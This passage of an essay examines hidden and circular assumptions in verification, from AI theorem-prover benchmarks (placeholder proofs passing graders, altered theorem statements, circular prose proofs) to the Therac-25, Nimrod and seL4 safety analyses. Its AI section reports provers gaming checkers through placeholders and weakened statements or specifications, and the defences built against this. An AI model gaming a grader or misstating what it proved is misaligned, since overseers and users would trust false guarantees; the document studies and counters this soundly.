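A later experiment better shows how often the small model relies on placeholders. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (August 2026), Vamshi and Yang tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and two other provers, Goedel and Kimina. They compared two ways of using a fixed number of attempts per problem. Either the prover wrote each proof separately, or a search program broke the problem into steps and directed more attempts to the steps that had led to successful proofs.

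They then ran an axiom report on every proof that compiled and removed those that depended on a placeholder. If a proof also contained the known suspicious pattern, they deleted the pattern and confirmed that the rest of the proof no longer compiled. The table gives the results for DeepSeek's model on the 659 problems then in PutnamBench.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
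|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Separate attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions failed the audit. Increasing the number of separate attempts from 32 to 128 had seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of those five solutions passed. The search method still did better than separate attempts, with 25 genuine solutions against 10.

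The search could in principle have made the problem worse, because it counts every proof that compiles as a success and so directs more attempts towards invalid proofs that compile. Vamshi and Yang do not claim that it did, and each figure comes from a single run.

They also found no placeholder in any successful proof by Goedel or Kimina. DeepSeek's model had none in its successful proofs on MiniF2F or two collections of physics problems, although it sometimes tried the suspicious pattern there. All three models used the same checker, so a gap in the checker cannot by itself explain the invalid proofs. DeepSeek's small model seems to have learned a pattern that the others did not, as one would expect if training had rewarded it.

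Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, which no longer had the original bug. When Morrison tested a similar false proof on that version, Lean recorded the theorem and warned about the `sorry` placeholder, which an axiom report then lists. Vamshi and Yang's grading software still passed the proofs, apparently because it searched the source text for the word `sorry`, and a command can insert the placeholder without that word appearing there. The later failures therefore seem to come more from the grading software than from Lean.

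*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, audited 635 proofs that developers had published for MiniF2F problems, 438 of them from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from the 72-billion-parameter version of Kimina. None contained a placeholder or used an axiom beyond Lean's standard three and those needed to trust its compiler.

The audit also applied a stricter trusted base, which leaves out the compiler. All 438 DeepSeek proofs still passed, but only 186 of Kimina's 197 did. The other eleven rely on the result of running a compiled program, as did the supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Trail of Bits. The compiler may well have calculated correctly in all eleven cases, but a reader who doesn't trust it would lower Kimina's score from 197 of 244 problems (81%) to 186 (76%).

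ProofGate did not find the invalid MiniF2F proof from 2025, but DeepSeek may have withdrawn that proof. DeepSeek's paper counts 439 solved problems in the two halves of MiniF2F, one more than the number of MiniF2F proofs that ProofGate checked. The 635 proofs that ProofGate checked in total include none for PutnamBench, where Vamshi and Yang found all their invalid proofs.

According to Yang and colleagues, the "released proofs" of MiniF2F problems by Goedel-Prover-V2 are only the problem statements, each with a placeholder where the proof should be, so they contain no proofs to audit. The clean audit result for Goedel comes from proofs that Vamshi and Yang generated themselves with its 8-billion-parameter version.

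### When the prover changes the theorem

A prover can also earn its reward by altering the statement. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that no dose exceeds 10, and the prover returns the version that assumes this bound as the hypothesis `limit`. The axiom report is clean, so someone has to compare the returned theorem with the one requested to find the added hypothesis.

In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Meituan's LongCat team (2026) built this comparison into the training of a prover with 560 billion parameters. After Lean accepts a proof, a second program converts the original statement and the submitted code into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, and rejects the proof if parts that should match differ. The extra hypothesis in the pump example would appear as an additional branch in the theorem's tree. The check is meant to catch altered theorem statements, mismatched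 conditions, axioms the model invented, and special settings that change how Lean reads the file. Only proofs that pass both Lean and this check become training examples.

Even with strict checking, the prover solved 97.1% of the MiniF2F test problems with 72 attempts at each, and 41.5% of PutnamBench with at most 220.

Comparing the text of two statements is still not enough. Rute pointed out in May 2025 that code placed before a theorem can change the meaning of a familiar symbol, so that the same text makes a different claim. In his example, a false equation passes the build, lean4checker and the axiom report, and Lean displays it exactly as written. To catch this, a checker has to compare the two statements after Lean has worked out what every symbol means. Rute asked Lean's developers for an official tool to do this, and comparator now does. Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that comparator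 would have caught the DeepSeek bug, but Lewis's homework grader caught it by looking for a named theorem from a trusted file, and comparator does the same.

Developers may still choose weaker checks to save time. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Chris Bailey objected that rechecking a whole library is too slow inside a training loop. Another participant, GasStationManager, had already argued that laboratories should accept some loss of speed because repairing a model after an expensive training run costs more. The evidence so far supports GasStationManager's view, at least for the faster checks. Vamshi and Yang could run an axiom report on every successful proof, and LongCat's developers could run a comparison of statements. A laboratory can leave the slowest checks for proofs it intends to publish.

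### Faults in the problems themselves

Comparing a theorem with the original statement does not help if the original is defective. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems, including MiniF2F, with about 10,000 problems altogether. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the checks certified a fault, such as a theorem with a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses, or an unsound axiom.

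These faults can make scores too high or too low. In an early version of one problem, a hypothesis required that no number smaller than N have a certain property, but the property was trivial to prove in Lean. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could get credit for a vacuous proof without doing the intended mathematics. If a problem file declares an axiom that states the answer, the prover only has to cite it.

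Other problems are impossible. One, from a collection that DeepSeek compiled, asks for a proof that every whole-number solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy makes x + u√3 a power of 2 + √3, where u = y − 2x. But the solution x = 0, y = 1 gives u = 1, so x + u√3 is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct expression is u + x√3, which equals 1 in this case. A prover can therefore succeed on this problem only by cheating, for example by getting a placeholder past the checker.

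Many of the 13 versions are copies of one another and repeat the same mistakes, so 398 divided by 10,000 is not an error rate. Most of the other warnings concern features of Lean's arithmetic that may cause errors. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, which may or may not matter in a given problem. Rute guessed that false problems outnumber vacuous ones in MiniF2F, so correcting the collection might well raise the provers' scores.

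### Programs that an AI writes and verifies

In mathematics, the person who sets the problem can fix the whole statement in advance. But when a customer asks for a verified program, the AI system has to supply part of what the theorem is about. For example, a hospital could leave the definition of `dose` blank, state that no dose may exceed 10, and ask for both a definition and a proof. The definition the system writes then determines whether the hospital's theorem is true.

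The system could pass every request to the motor and add the precondition that no request exceeds 10, as in the Dafny program that passed all five tests. Comparing the submission with the hospital's specification would reveal the extra precondition, as such a comparison reveals changes to a theorem. If the system had added an `assume` statement or an axiom instead, a list of the program's unproved assumptions would show it.

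A weak specification is harder to detect because there may be nothing to compare it with. A pump that always gives 0 units satisfies the hospital's theorem. If the hospital also requires the dose to equal the request whenever the request is at most 10, the pump that always gives 0 fails and the clamp still passes. If the AI system also writes the specification, it can avoid difficult work by omitting such a requirement. The proof may then be sound, with no circular assumption. Mutation tests can help expose the gap.

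In the same discussion as Rute, Niels Voss considered a homework exercise in which a program receives a number n and must return a prime greater than n. A program that runs forever never returns a wrong answer, so it meets a specification that covers only the answers returned. With such a specification, the customer must also ask for a proof that the program stops.

Voss also pointed out that programs need a larger trusted base than theorems. Lean's compiler replaces hundreds of library functions with faster versions. Users have to trust that each replacement behaves like the definition in the proof, and the axiom report does not track these replacements. GasStationManager fears that a model will find a flaw of this kind and nobody will notice until the model is in use. The model could then "prove" that its code does one thing while the code does another, and the code would run with the privileges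 people give to verified software.

### Circular arguments in ordinary prose

AI systems also write proofs in English, which have no axiom report. A writer can slip in an unproved premise with "clearly" or "it follows that", and a grader that may be another AI system has to notice it.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often circular reasoning occurs in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. They set 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, and sorted the failed proofs of two models by type of error. They define circular reasoning as using the target conclusion, or an equivalent statement, as a premise in its own derivation. In their example, a model tries to prove that a relation is a partial order, a way of ranking things in which no two different elements can each come before the other. The model assumes that the relation is a partial order, infers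 that it has no cycles, and uses this to prove that no two different elements each precede the other. In that setting, the last two claims are equivalent.

| Error in a failed proof | GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 4 | 11 |
| Unjustified assumption | 10 | 16 |
| Unjustified logical leap | 13 | 41 |
| All failed proofs | 94 | 177 |

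Circular reasoning accounts for 4% of failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6% of those by Intern-S2, a smaller open model. Circular reasoning and unjustified assumptions together account for about 15% of each model's failures. An unjustified assumption is a condition not given in the problem, such as that a space has finitely many dimensions.

The true numbers may be higher, because the table includes only proofs that an automatic grader rejected. The grader runs eight times on each proof and accepts it only if all eight runs find it correct. On 94 proofs that its developers held back for testing, it rejected 85% of the invalid ones, so it may have accepted some circular proofs.

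Kong and colleagues also tested how well general AI models grade proofs, using 888 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had already judged. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs but accepted 112, including 3 circular ones. Intern-S2 rejected 39% and accepted 251, including 6 circular ones. Kong and colleagues do not report how many of the 888 proofs were circular, so the share of circular proofs each model caught is unknown.

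Stricter grading also led GPT-5.5 to reject 95 valid proofs, while Intern-S2 rejected only 17. GPT-5.5 nearly always rejected them because it was too strict about things such as conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation.

The error both graders missed most often was the unjustified logical leap, which accounted for 51 of GPT-5.5's wrong acceptances and 100 of Intern-S2's. Some of these leaps may conceal circular premises. If a proof states its conclusion after "it follows that" and gives no reason, a grader cannot tell whether the writer had a valid argument in mind or had assumed the result.

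## The Therac-25 and Nimrod safety analyses, which assumed a safe machine

Engineers who certify a machine also argue mostly in prose, and a premise can go unnoticed in a certification document as easily as in an AI-written proof. Fatal accidents followed two such documents, one for the Therac-25 and one for the Nimrod. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987. The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people on board. Neither document contained a formal proof, but the people responsible for each assumed much of what they were supposed to show.

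### Fault trees and safety cases

A fault tree starts from an event that must never happen and works back through its possible causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough to produce the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur together. The analyst keeps dividing causes until only "basic events" remain whose probability someone can estimate, such as the failure of a single resistor.

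Suppose the drug pump has a separate monitor that blocks any command above 10 units. Its fault tree could be:

dose above 10 = motor delivers too much OR (controller commands too much AND monitor fails to block it)

Suppose the three basic events have probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ per request (invented figures). If the controller and the monitor fail independently, the AND gate gives 10⁻⁷, and the OR gate then gives at most 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The same sum limited the uncertainty of the clamp version, and it is valid only if the tree includes every cause.

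Now suppose the manufacturer removes the monitor. A controller fault can then reach the patient unchecked, so the total rises to about 10⁻⁴. An analyst who leaves out programming errors and counts only chip failures, at 10⁻⁹, will still report about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too low. With the monitor in place, the same omission would have made hardly any difference.

A fault tree often supplies part of the evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence lists several reasons for writing safety cases, including that the law gives written evidence more weight than verbal testimony and that a written record helps an organization whose staff change often. The official review of the Nimrod accident, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, puts finding and dealing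 with potentially catastrophic hazards before they cause an accident first. A document can serve well as legal evidence and as a record for changing staff without helping anyone find or deal with those hazards.

### What the 1983 analysis left out

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times greater, because the beam has to pass through a metal target and a filter that absorbs most of it. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the machine fires an X-ray-strength beam while the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient receives a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for many of these checks.

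Nobody investigated the accidents officially, so Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced the story together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They report that AECL carried out a fault-tree analysis in March 1983 and made three assumptions about the computer:

1. Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis did not include any that remained.
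2. Software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
3. Computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances, such as alpha particles.

The fault tree nevertheless had boxes for the computer. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL's report justified neither number. Judging by its assumptions, both covered only hardware failures. The second number was therefore an estimate of how often a bad chip or a stray particle would make the computer choose the wrong mode, but the label makes it easy to read as the chance that the computer does so for any reason.

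Leaving operators' mistakes aside, the Therac-25 could overdose someone through a hardware failure or a programming error. The fault tree examined hardware failures. Its first assumption excluded programming errors, although nearly all responsibility for safety rested on the software. At best, the analysis established that an overdose was very unlikely if no programming error caused one. AECL later dropped that condition and treated overdoses as impossible.

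Rushby's strict test flags S, but it also flags every other branch of a complete fault tree, because a machine that never overdoses anyone has no fault of any kind that causes overdoses. S should therefore be judged by its independent support, and AECL claimed to have some.

AECL's quality assurance manager testified that the company had done a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and had mostly tested the complete machine. He told a meeting of users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

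Such experience is evidence, but it can't support numbers as small as those in the tree. If each treatment has probability p of going wrong, the chance of n treatments in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on system safety, that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. At that 5% level, 30,000 treatments without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1 in 10,000. If 4 × 10⁻⁹ was a probability per treatment, it was 25,000 times smaller than that limit.

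Much of the Therac-25's code came from the Therac-6 and Therac-20. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the analysts assumed that this code had no design problems because it had run for many years without detectable errors. But it did contain errors, including one that overdosed patients on the Therac-25. After the accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, investigated why his Therac-20 kept blowing fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it. The students triggered the same error by making unusual corrections at the keyboard, but protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. The Therac-20's good safety record was therefore partly due to hardware that AECL had left out of the Therac-25.

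### Six overdoses and two programming errors

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s. A typical single treatment dose is about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The table gives later estimates of the doses the six patients received.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | one or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | the suspected fault was not possible |
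| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | a faulty switch on the turntable |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | unknown, but less than in 1987 | no malfunction could have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | an overdose was impossible; perhaps an electrical fault |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | about 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | a programming error, after the hospital had reproduced it |
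| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | a different programming error, after a week of hardware checks |

Both Tyler patients died from their overdoses. The second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died from complications related to his.

At Tyler, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, changed it to "e" for electrons and finished within 8 seconds. The computer needed about 8 seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam, and it checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. One part of the program read the corrected entry and positioned the turntable for electrons, but another part missed the correction and kept the X-ray settings for the beam. The program apparently didn't check that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

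The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the radiation detectors. In March the operator, who was used to harmless interruptions, pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. After the second accident, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, practised with her until he could type fast enough to produce the message at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction until he told them that typing speed mattered.

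In the 1987 error, the program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a certain number was 0. To keep the number from being 0, the programmer had the computer add 1 to it each time the set-up routine ran, which was several hundred times per treatment. But the number was stored in a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to 0 on every 256th pass. An operator at Yakima gave the "set" command at such a moment, while the turntable was still in a position meant only for aligning the patient with a light. The beam came on at full energy without the target in place. AECL fixed the error by always setting the number to a fixed value other than 0.

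The computer executed its program correctly in both accidents, and neither required a worn part or a stray particle. Both errors therefore belonged to the category that the 1983 analysis had excluded.

### Rejecting reports of an overdose because overdoses were impossible

After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected one of the small switches that signal the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, and the company told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. It nevertheless redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals the new version was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude".

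If the claimed 100,000-fold improvement in safety applied to the whole machine, it assumed that everything except the switches, including the software, contributed at most a hundred-thousandth of the risk. If the switches account for a share s of the total risk, making them perfect improves safety by a factor of only 1/(1 − s). When s is one half, the risk halves. For a factor of 100,000, s must be at least 0.99999. An FDA official later thought that the Hamilton overdose was probably caused by the same software error as the 1987 accident at Yakima.

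Others had proposed a way to avoid relying on this premise. In September 1985 an independent consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device that would verify the turntable's position without the computer, and the Canadian regulator asked AECL for one in November. AECL did not announce one until February 1987.

By then the safety claim had affected how people read the evidence. When the Yakima hospital asked in January 1986 whether the machine could have injured its patient, AECL replied that no malfunction or operator error could have done so. It gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about Hamilton. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed a malfunction was possible, given such an improvement in safety. When AECL's engineers went to Tyler after the March accident, they reportedly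 said that the machine could not overdose a patient. According to Hager, they also said they knew of no other overexposures.

This reasoning was fully circular because AECL treated a reported overdose as impossible on the grounds that the machine was safe, then cited the absence of overdoses as evidence that it was safe. The accident record was not independent evidence, since an overdose could enter it only after someone had stopped assuming the machine was safe. The hospitals relied on AECL's assurances, and AECL relied partly on the hospitals' supposedly clean records.

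After the accidents, AECL did another analysis and gave every software event the same failure rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the software's past performance. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. He found no faulty path in the parts that spread the beam and select its energy, but the code was too complex for him to be confident in it, so AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions. The interlocks were a better remedy than a more exact failure rate, because a patient would now be in danger only if the software and the interlock both failed.

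Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson still found engineers putting too much confidence in software, and software often controlling the hardware backups.

### The Nimrod was "safe anyway"

Nimrod aircraft XV230 was on a mission over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when a fire started in its lower fuselage. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, said in a speech that the cause was fuel leaking onto hot pipes (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

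The fleet had received a safety case only 18 months earlier. BAE Systems prepared it with a Ministry of Defence project team, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. *The Nimrod Review* called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

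Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A safety argument is only paperwork if everyone already believes its conclusion. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the work as an "archaeological" exercise, in which people searched old design data and other documents for evidence that the aircraft was safe and did not look for gaps in its safety.

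BAE Systems also left much of the work unfinished, with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The ministry's team wrongly rated H73, the fire hazard that destroyed XV230, as "Tolerable".

Baber, who led the ministry's team, said in evidence reported by Army Technology that the analysis had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have required further action. A fuel fire in an unreachable compartment would clearly be serious, so the hazard was tolerable only if it was very unlikely. Baber also called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe. An engineer could have seen this flaw by looking at the compartment, without first deciding whether the aircraft was safe.

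QinetiQ, as independent adviser, should have caught this rating but did not. *The Nimrod Review* found that it had signed off BAE Systems' work without reading the reports. The inquiry also said that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked intelligent questions, and Human Factors 101 adds that the ministry had "outsourced its thinking" along with the safety case. An adviser's signature adds no support to a document the adviser has not read, though anyone who sees the signature will probably assume that it does.

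### Circular reasoning or weak evidence?

"Safe anyway" was not a circular premise, because anyone can check thirty years of flying without assuming that the aircraft is safe. The mistake was to treat this evidence as decisive. Even if the fleet had flown for 30 years without any fire of this kind, that would rule out only rates above about one fire every ten years (3/30 per year, by the same calculation as for the Therac-25). The record would also be a poor guide to the future if the aircraft were ageing or their equipment had changed. And a safety case is supposed to find hazards that have not yet caused an accident, which a good record cannot reveal.

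The circularity entered when people used the belief to decide how hard to look. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that an aircraft has no serious undiscovered hazard. A careful team would find such a hazard nine times out of ten if there were one. When a careful team finds nothing, the reader's confidence should rise to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99

A team that is certain of the answer in advance might report no problem whatever the aircraft's condition. The calculation then gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9, the figure the reader started with. The reviewer of the axiom version of the pump proof was in the same position. The real Nimrod team was probably between these extremes, since it did list H73 as a hazard. But a reader who counted the flying record and the safety case as two separate reasons for confidence was largely counting the record twice.

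The Therac-25 analysis also combined an unstated premise with circular reasoning. In 1983, AECL left out a premise on which most of its conclusion depended, and it had only weak evidence for that premise. By 1986, it was using the conclusion to dismiss evidence against that conclusion. The 1983 report stated its assumption about software openly, so the greater danger came later, when people repeated the result without the assumption.

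### Fallacies in other safety cases

Safety engineers have tried to list such mistakes to help reviewers recognize them. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) narrowed five general catalogues of fallacies to 33 that seemed likely to occur in safety cases. One of its eight categories is circular reasoning, through either a premise or a definition.

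Before drawing up the list, two of them had read three real safety arguments. Together they found 29 fallacies in a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, 14 in a preliminary study for managing all European airspace as one, and 2 in the case for a Swiss radioactive waste store that has to remain safe for ten million years. They recorded no circular arguments. The most common fault, with 16 instances, was a premise that was irrelevant to its claim. For example, the plan for closer spacing gave four reasons to think the design of the crews' training was valid, but three were only that somebody had specified parts of the training.

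The study of European airspace argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be safe, without considering what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. Assume-guarantee reasoning is designed to avoid this mistake.

Three documents are too few to show that circular arguments are rare in safety cases, and the method would have missed the kind that mattered most here. The reviewers examined the form of each argument and did not assess the systems themselves. A sentence such as "hazard H73 is improbable" has no flaw in its form, so a reviewer has to ask its writers whether it rests on leak records or on a belief that the aircraft is safe. Greenwell and colleagues also left wishful thinking off their list because it is very unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety argument. That is true, and it is one reason reviewers can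 miss it.

### Does a safety case encourage its authors to look for good news?

Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25, came to think that the safety case format is part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe instead.

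John Rushby, who also tested Anselm's premises, and Robin Bloomfield propose a different remedy. Their method, Assurance 2.0, keeps the safety case but requires the people writing it to record doubts about their own claims, along with counter-arguments and their reasons for rejecting them. They must also consider how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Doing this for the Nimrod would have shown how little a search for reassuring documents could add to the case that the aircraft was safe.

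The two remedies are more alike than they sound, since an engineer who seriously tries to answer a recorded doubt is trying to show that the system is unsafe. But recording a doubt is not enough. AECL's analysts wrote that programming errors might remain, and BAE Systems marked 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "Open", yet both machines stayed in service. Assurance 2.0 would have helped only if somebody with the authority to refuse approval had refused it until the authors answered the doubts. Leveson's remedy has a similar weakness, because a team that is sure its machine is safe may not try hard to show otherwise.

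Both remedies also need people who can spot what is missing, and there is some evidence that reviewers differ widely in this ability. The table compares what the two readers in the 2006 study found.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Swiss waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

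(The readers later agreed that one of A's three objections to the waste store was mistaken.) Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were on both readers' lists. This understates their agreement, because A stopped marking one repeated error, premises that did not bear on their claims, after the first few instances, while B marked every one. But that error explains only part of the gap, since the readers found 13 other fallacies in the plan for closer spacing and none was on both lists.

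Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to find out whether their list makes reviewers more accurate. Ten years later, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, still described reviewing as manual work that needs expensive expertise, and proposed automating part of it. Software could compare a claim's wording with that of its premises. The faulty premise in the Therac-25 analysis would have been harder to detect this way, because it was an event missing from the tree.

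## The seL4 kernel and aircraft software, where assumptions are published

seL4's developers publish their assumptions on the project's website, unlike AECL, whose assumption about software soon went unmentioned. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls the processor and decides which other programs may use which parts of the memory. An error in the kernel can defeat every other protection on the machine. seL4 is a *micro*kernel, so it does only what a kernel must and leaves jobs such as running a network card to ordinary programs.

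The central proof shows that seL4's C code follows its formal specification. According to the seL4 project, this rules out classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows. On some processors, further proofs cover integrity (a program cannot change data it has no right to change) and confidentiality (secrets do not leak).

The team finished the first version of the proof in 2009. The kernel then had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long. The team estimated that the work took roughly 20 person-years, including tools that later projects could reuse. Testing had already found 16 faults in the C code, and verification found another 144.

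### What the seL4 proof takes on trust

An early article by the team, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. The current list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, is more detailed. (Assembly code consists of the processor's own instructions. A cache holds fast copies of parts of the memory. Virtual memory gives each program its own addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations. Direct memory access, or DMA, lets a device write to memory without going through the processor.)

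| Assumption about | What users take on trust | Support outside the main proof |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | about 340 lines on Arm processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel | manual review |
| Hardware | it behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | users must keep it within its operating conditions |
| Caches and address translation | the assembly code manages them correctly, so they do not affect the kernel's behaviour | manual review |
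| Boot code | about 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it in a consistent starting state | manual review, and a proof about an earlier version |
| Virtual memory | the developers identified every condition that the kernel has to meet | a machine-checked proof that it meets the conditions they identified |
| DMA | devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave | users can leave them out or verify their drivers |
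| Information channels (for confidentiality only) | the hardware model includes every way that a secret could leak | none, because the developers know it to be false |

To test whether any of these assumptions restates the conclusion, suppose a programmer adds a bug to the C code that lets one program overwrite another's memory. The assumptions in the table could all still be true, but the kernel would no longer meet its specification, and Isabelle/HOL, the team's proof assistant, would reject the proof. The pump's axiom `dose_le_ten` fails this test, because a bug that makes the controller give 11 units also makes the axiom false.

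The assembly code comes closest to being an exception, because the developers assume that its 340 lines are correct. That is not circular as long as they claim only that the *C code* is correct. But if a salesman says that mathematicians have proved the whole kernel correct, the proof assumes part of what he claims. June Andronick of the seL4 project warns against similar shortcuts in her slides, *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* She points out that someone who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs do not cover every configuration. She adds that a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified, since that also depends on how its builders design and initialize it.

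A published list of assumptions helps only if it is complete. For the C code, the proof assistant enforces this, because the proof fails if anything is missing. According to a post on the project's forum, *Which code is verified?*, every function in the file that goes to the compiler has a proof, is covered by an explicit assumption, or never runs as part of the kernel.

Virtual memory has no such safeguard. The kernel controls the tables that translate addresses, so a wrong entry could change what the kernel itself reads from memory. The proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and the developers justify this by proving conditions on the kernel's behavior. Those conditions are themselves proved under the same assumption. The reasoning can still be sound if each step relies only on the tables that earlier steps left behind, as in the proof about the two counters.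 But Isabelle/HOL does not check that the conditions are sufficient, and the developers admit that "you have to trust us" on this point.

### Replacing trust in the compiler

The original proof covered seL4's C code but not the machine code that the processor runs, and a compiler can turn correct C into faulty machine code. The team closed this gap with an automatic tool rather than a verified compiler. After each compilation, the tool tries to prove that the machine code does what the C code does. If the compiler has made a relevant mistake, that proof should fail.

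The tool supports 32-bit Arm and RISC-V processors, and on other processors users still have to trust their compiler. The tool relies on two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, for part of the work, so its users have to trust those too. The project says these solvers give less assurance than Isabelle/HOL. An error in the machine code would now go unnoticed only if the compiler made a mistake and the checking tools missed it.

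Developers can prove an assumption and later have to assume it again, as happened with seL4's boot code. The team once proved a version of this code correct against a precise, executable specification, but the code has changed since then, and its correctness is back on the list of assumptions.

The wording of the list has also become more exact. In an older version on the website of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the assumption was that the hardware works "according to specification". In the current version, the assumption is that it works as the *formal model* predicts. A processor could follow its manual and still violate the newer assumption if the people who wrote the model had misread it.

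The developers say that their assumption about information channels is false. Their hardware model leaves out timing, so it does not cover a program that infers another's secret from how long an operation takes. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but it shows only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. Anyone who needs protection against timing attacks needs other evidence for it.

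### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

Developers do not always know which of their assumptions are false. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 faults in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, found during a search that lasted more than eight months. Each prototype stores copies of the same data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when messages are lost or, in two of the prototypes, when a computer crashes. The researchers read the code and specifications, tested the systems with simulated network and disk problems, and checked whether a fault in one system also occurred in the others.

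| System | Interfaces | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 |

The interfaces connect the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi's server, for instance, assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's entire request. When a request arrived in two pieces, the server tried to interpret the first piece on its own and crashed. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the data.

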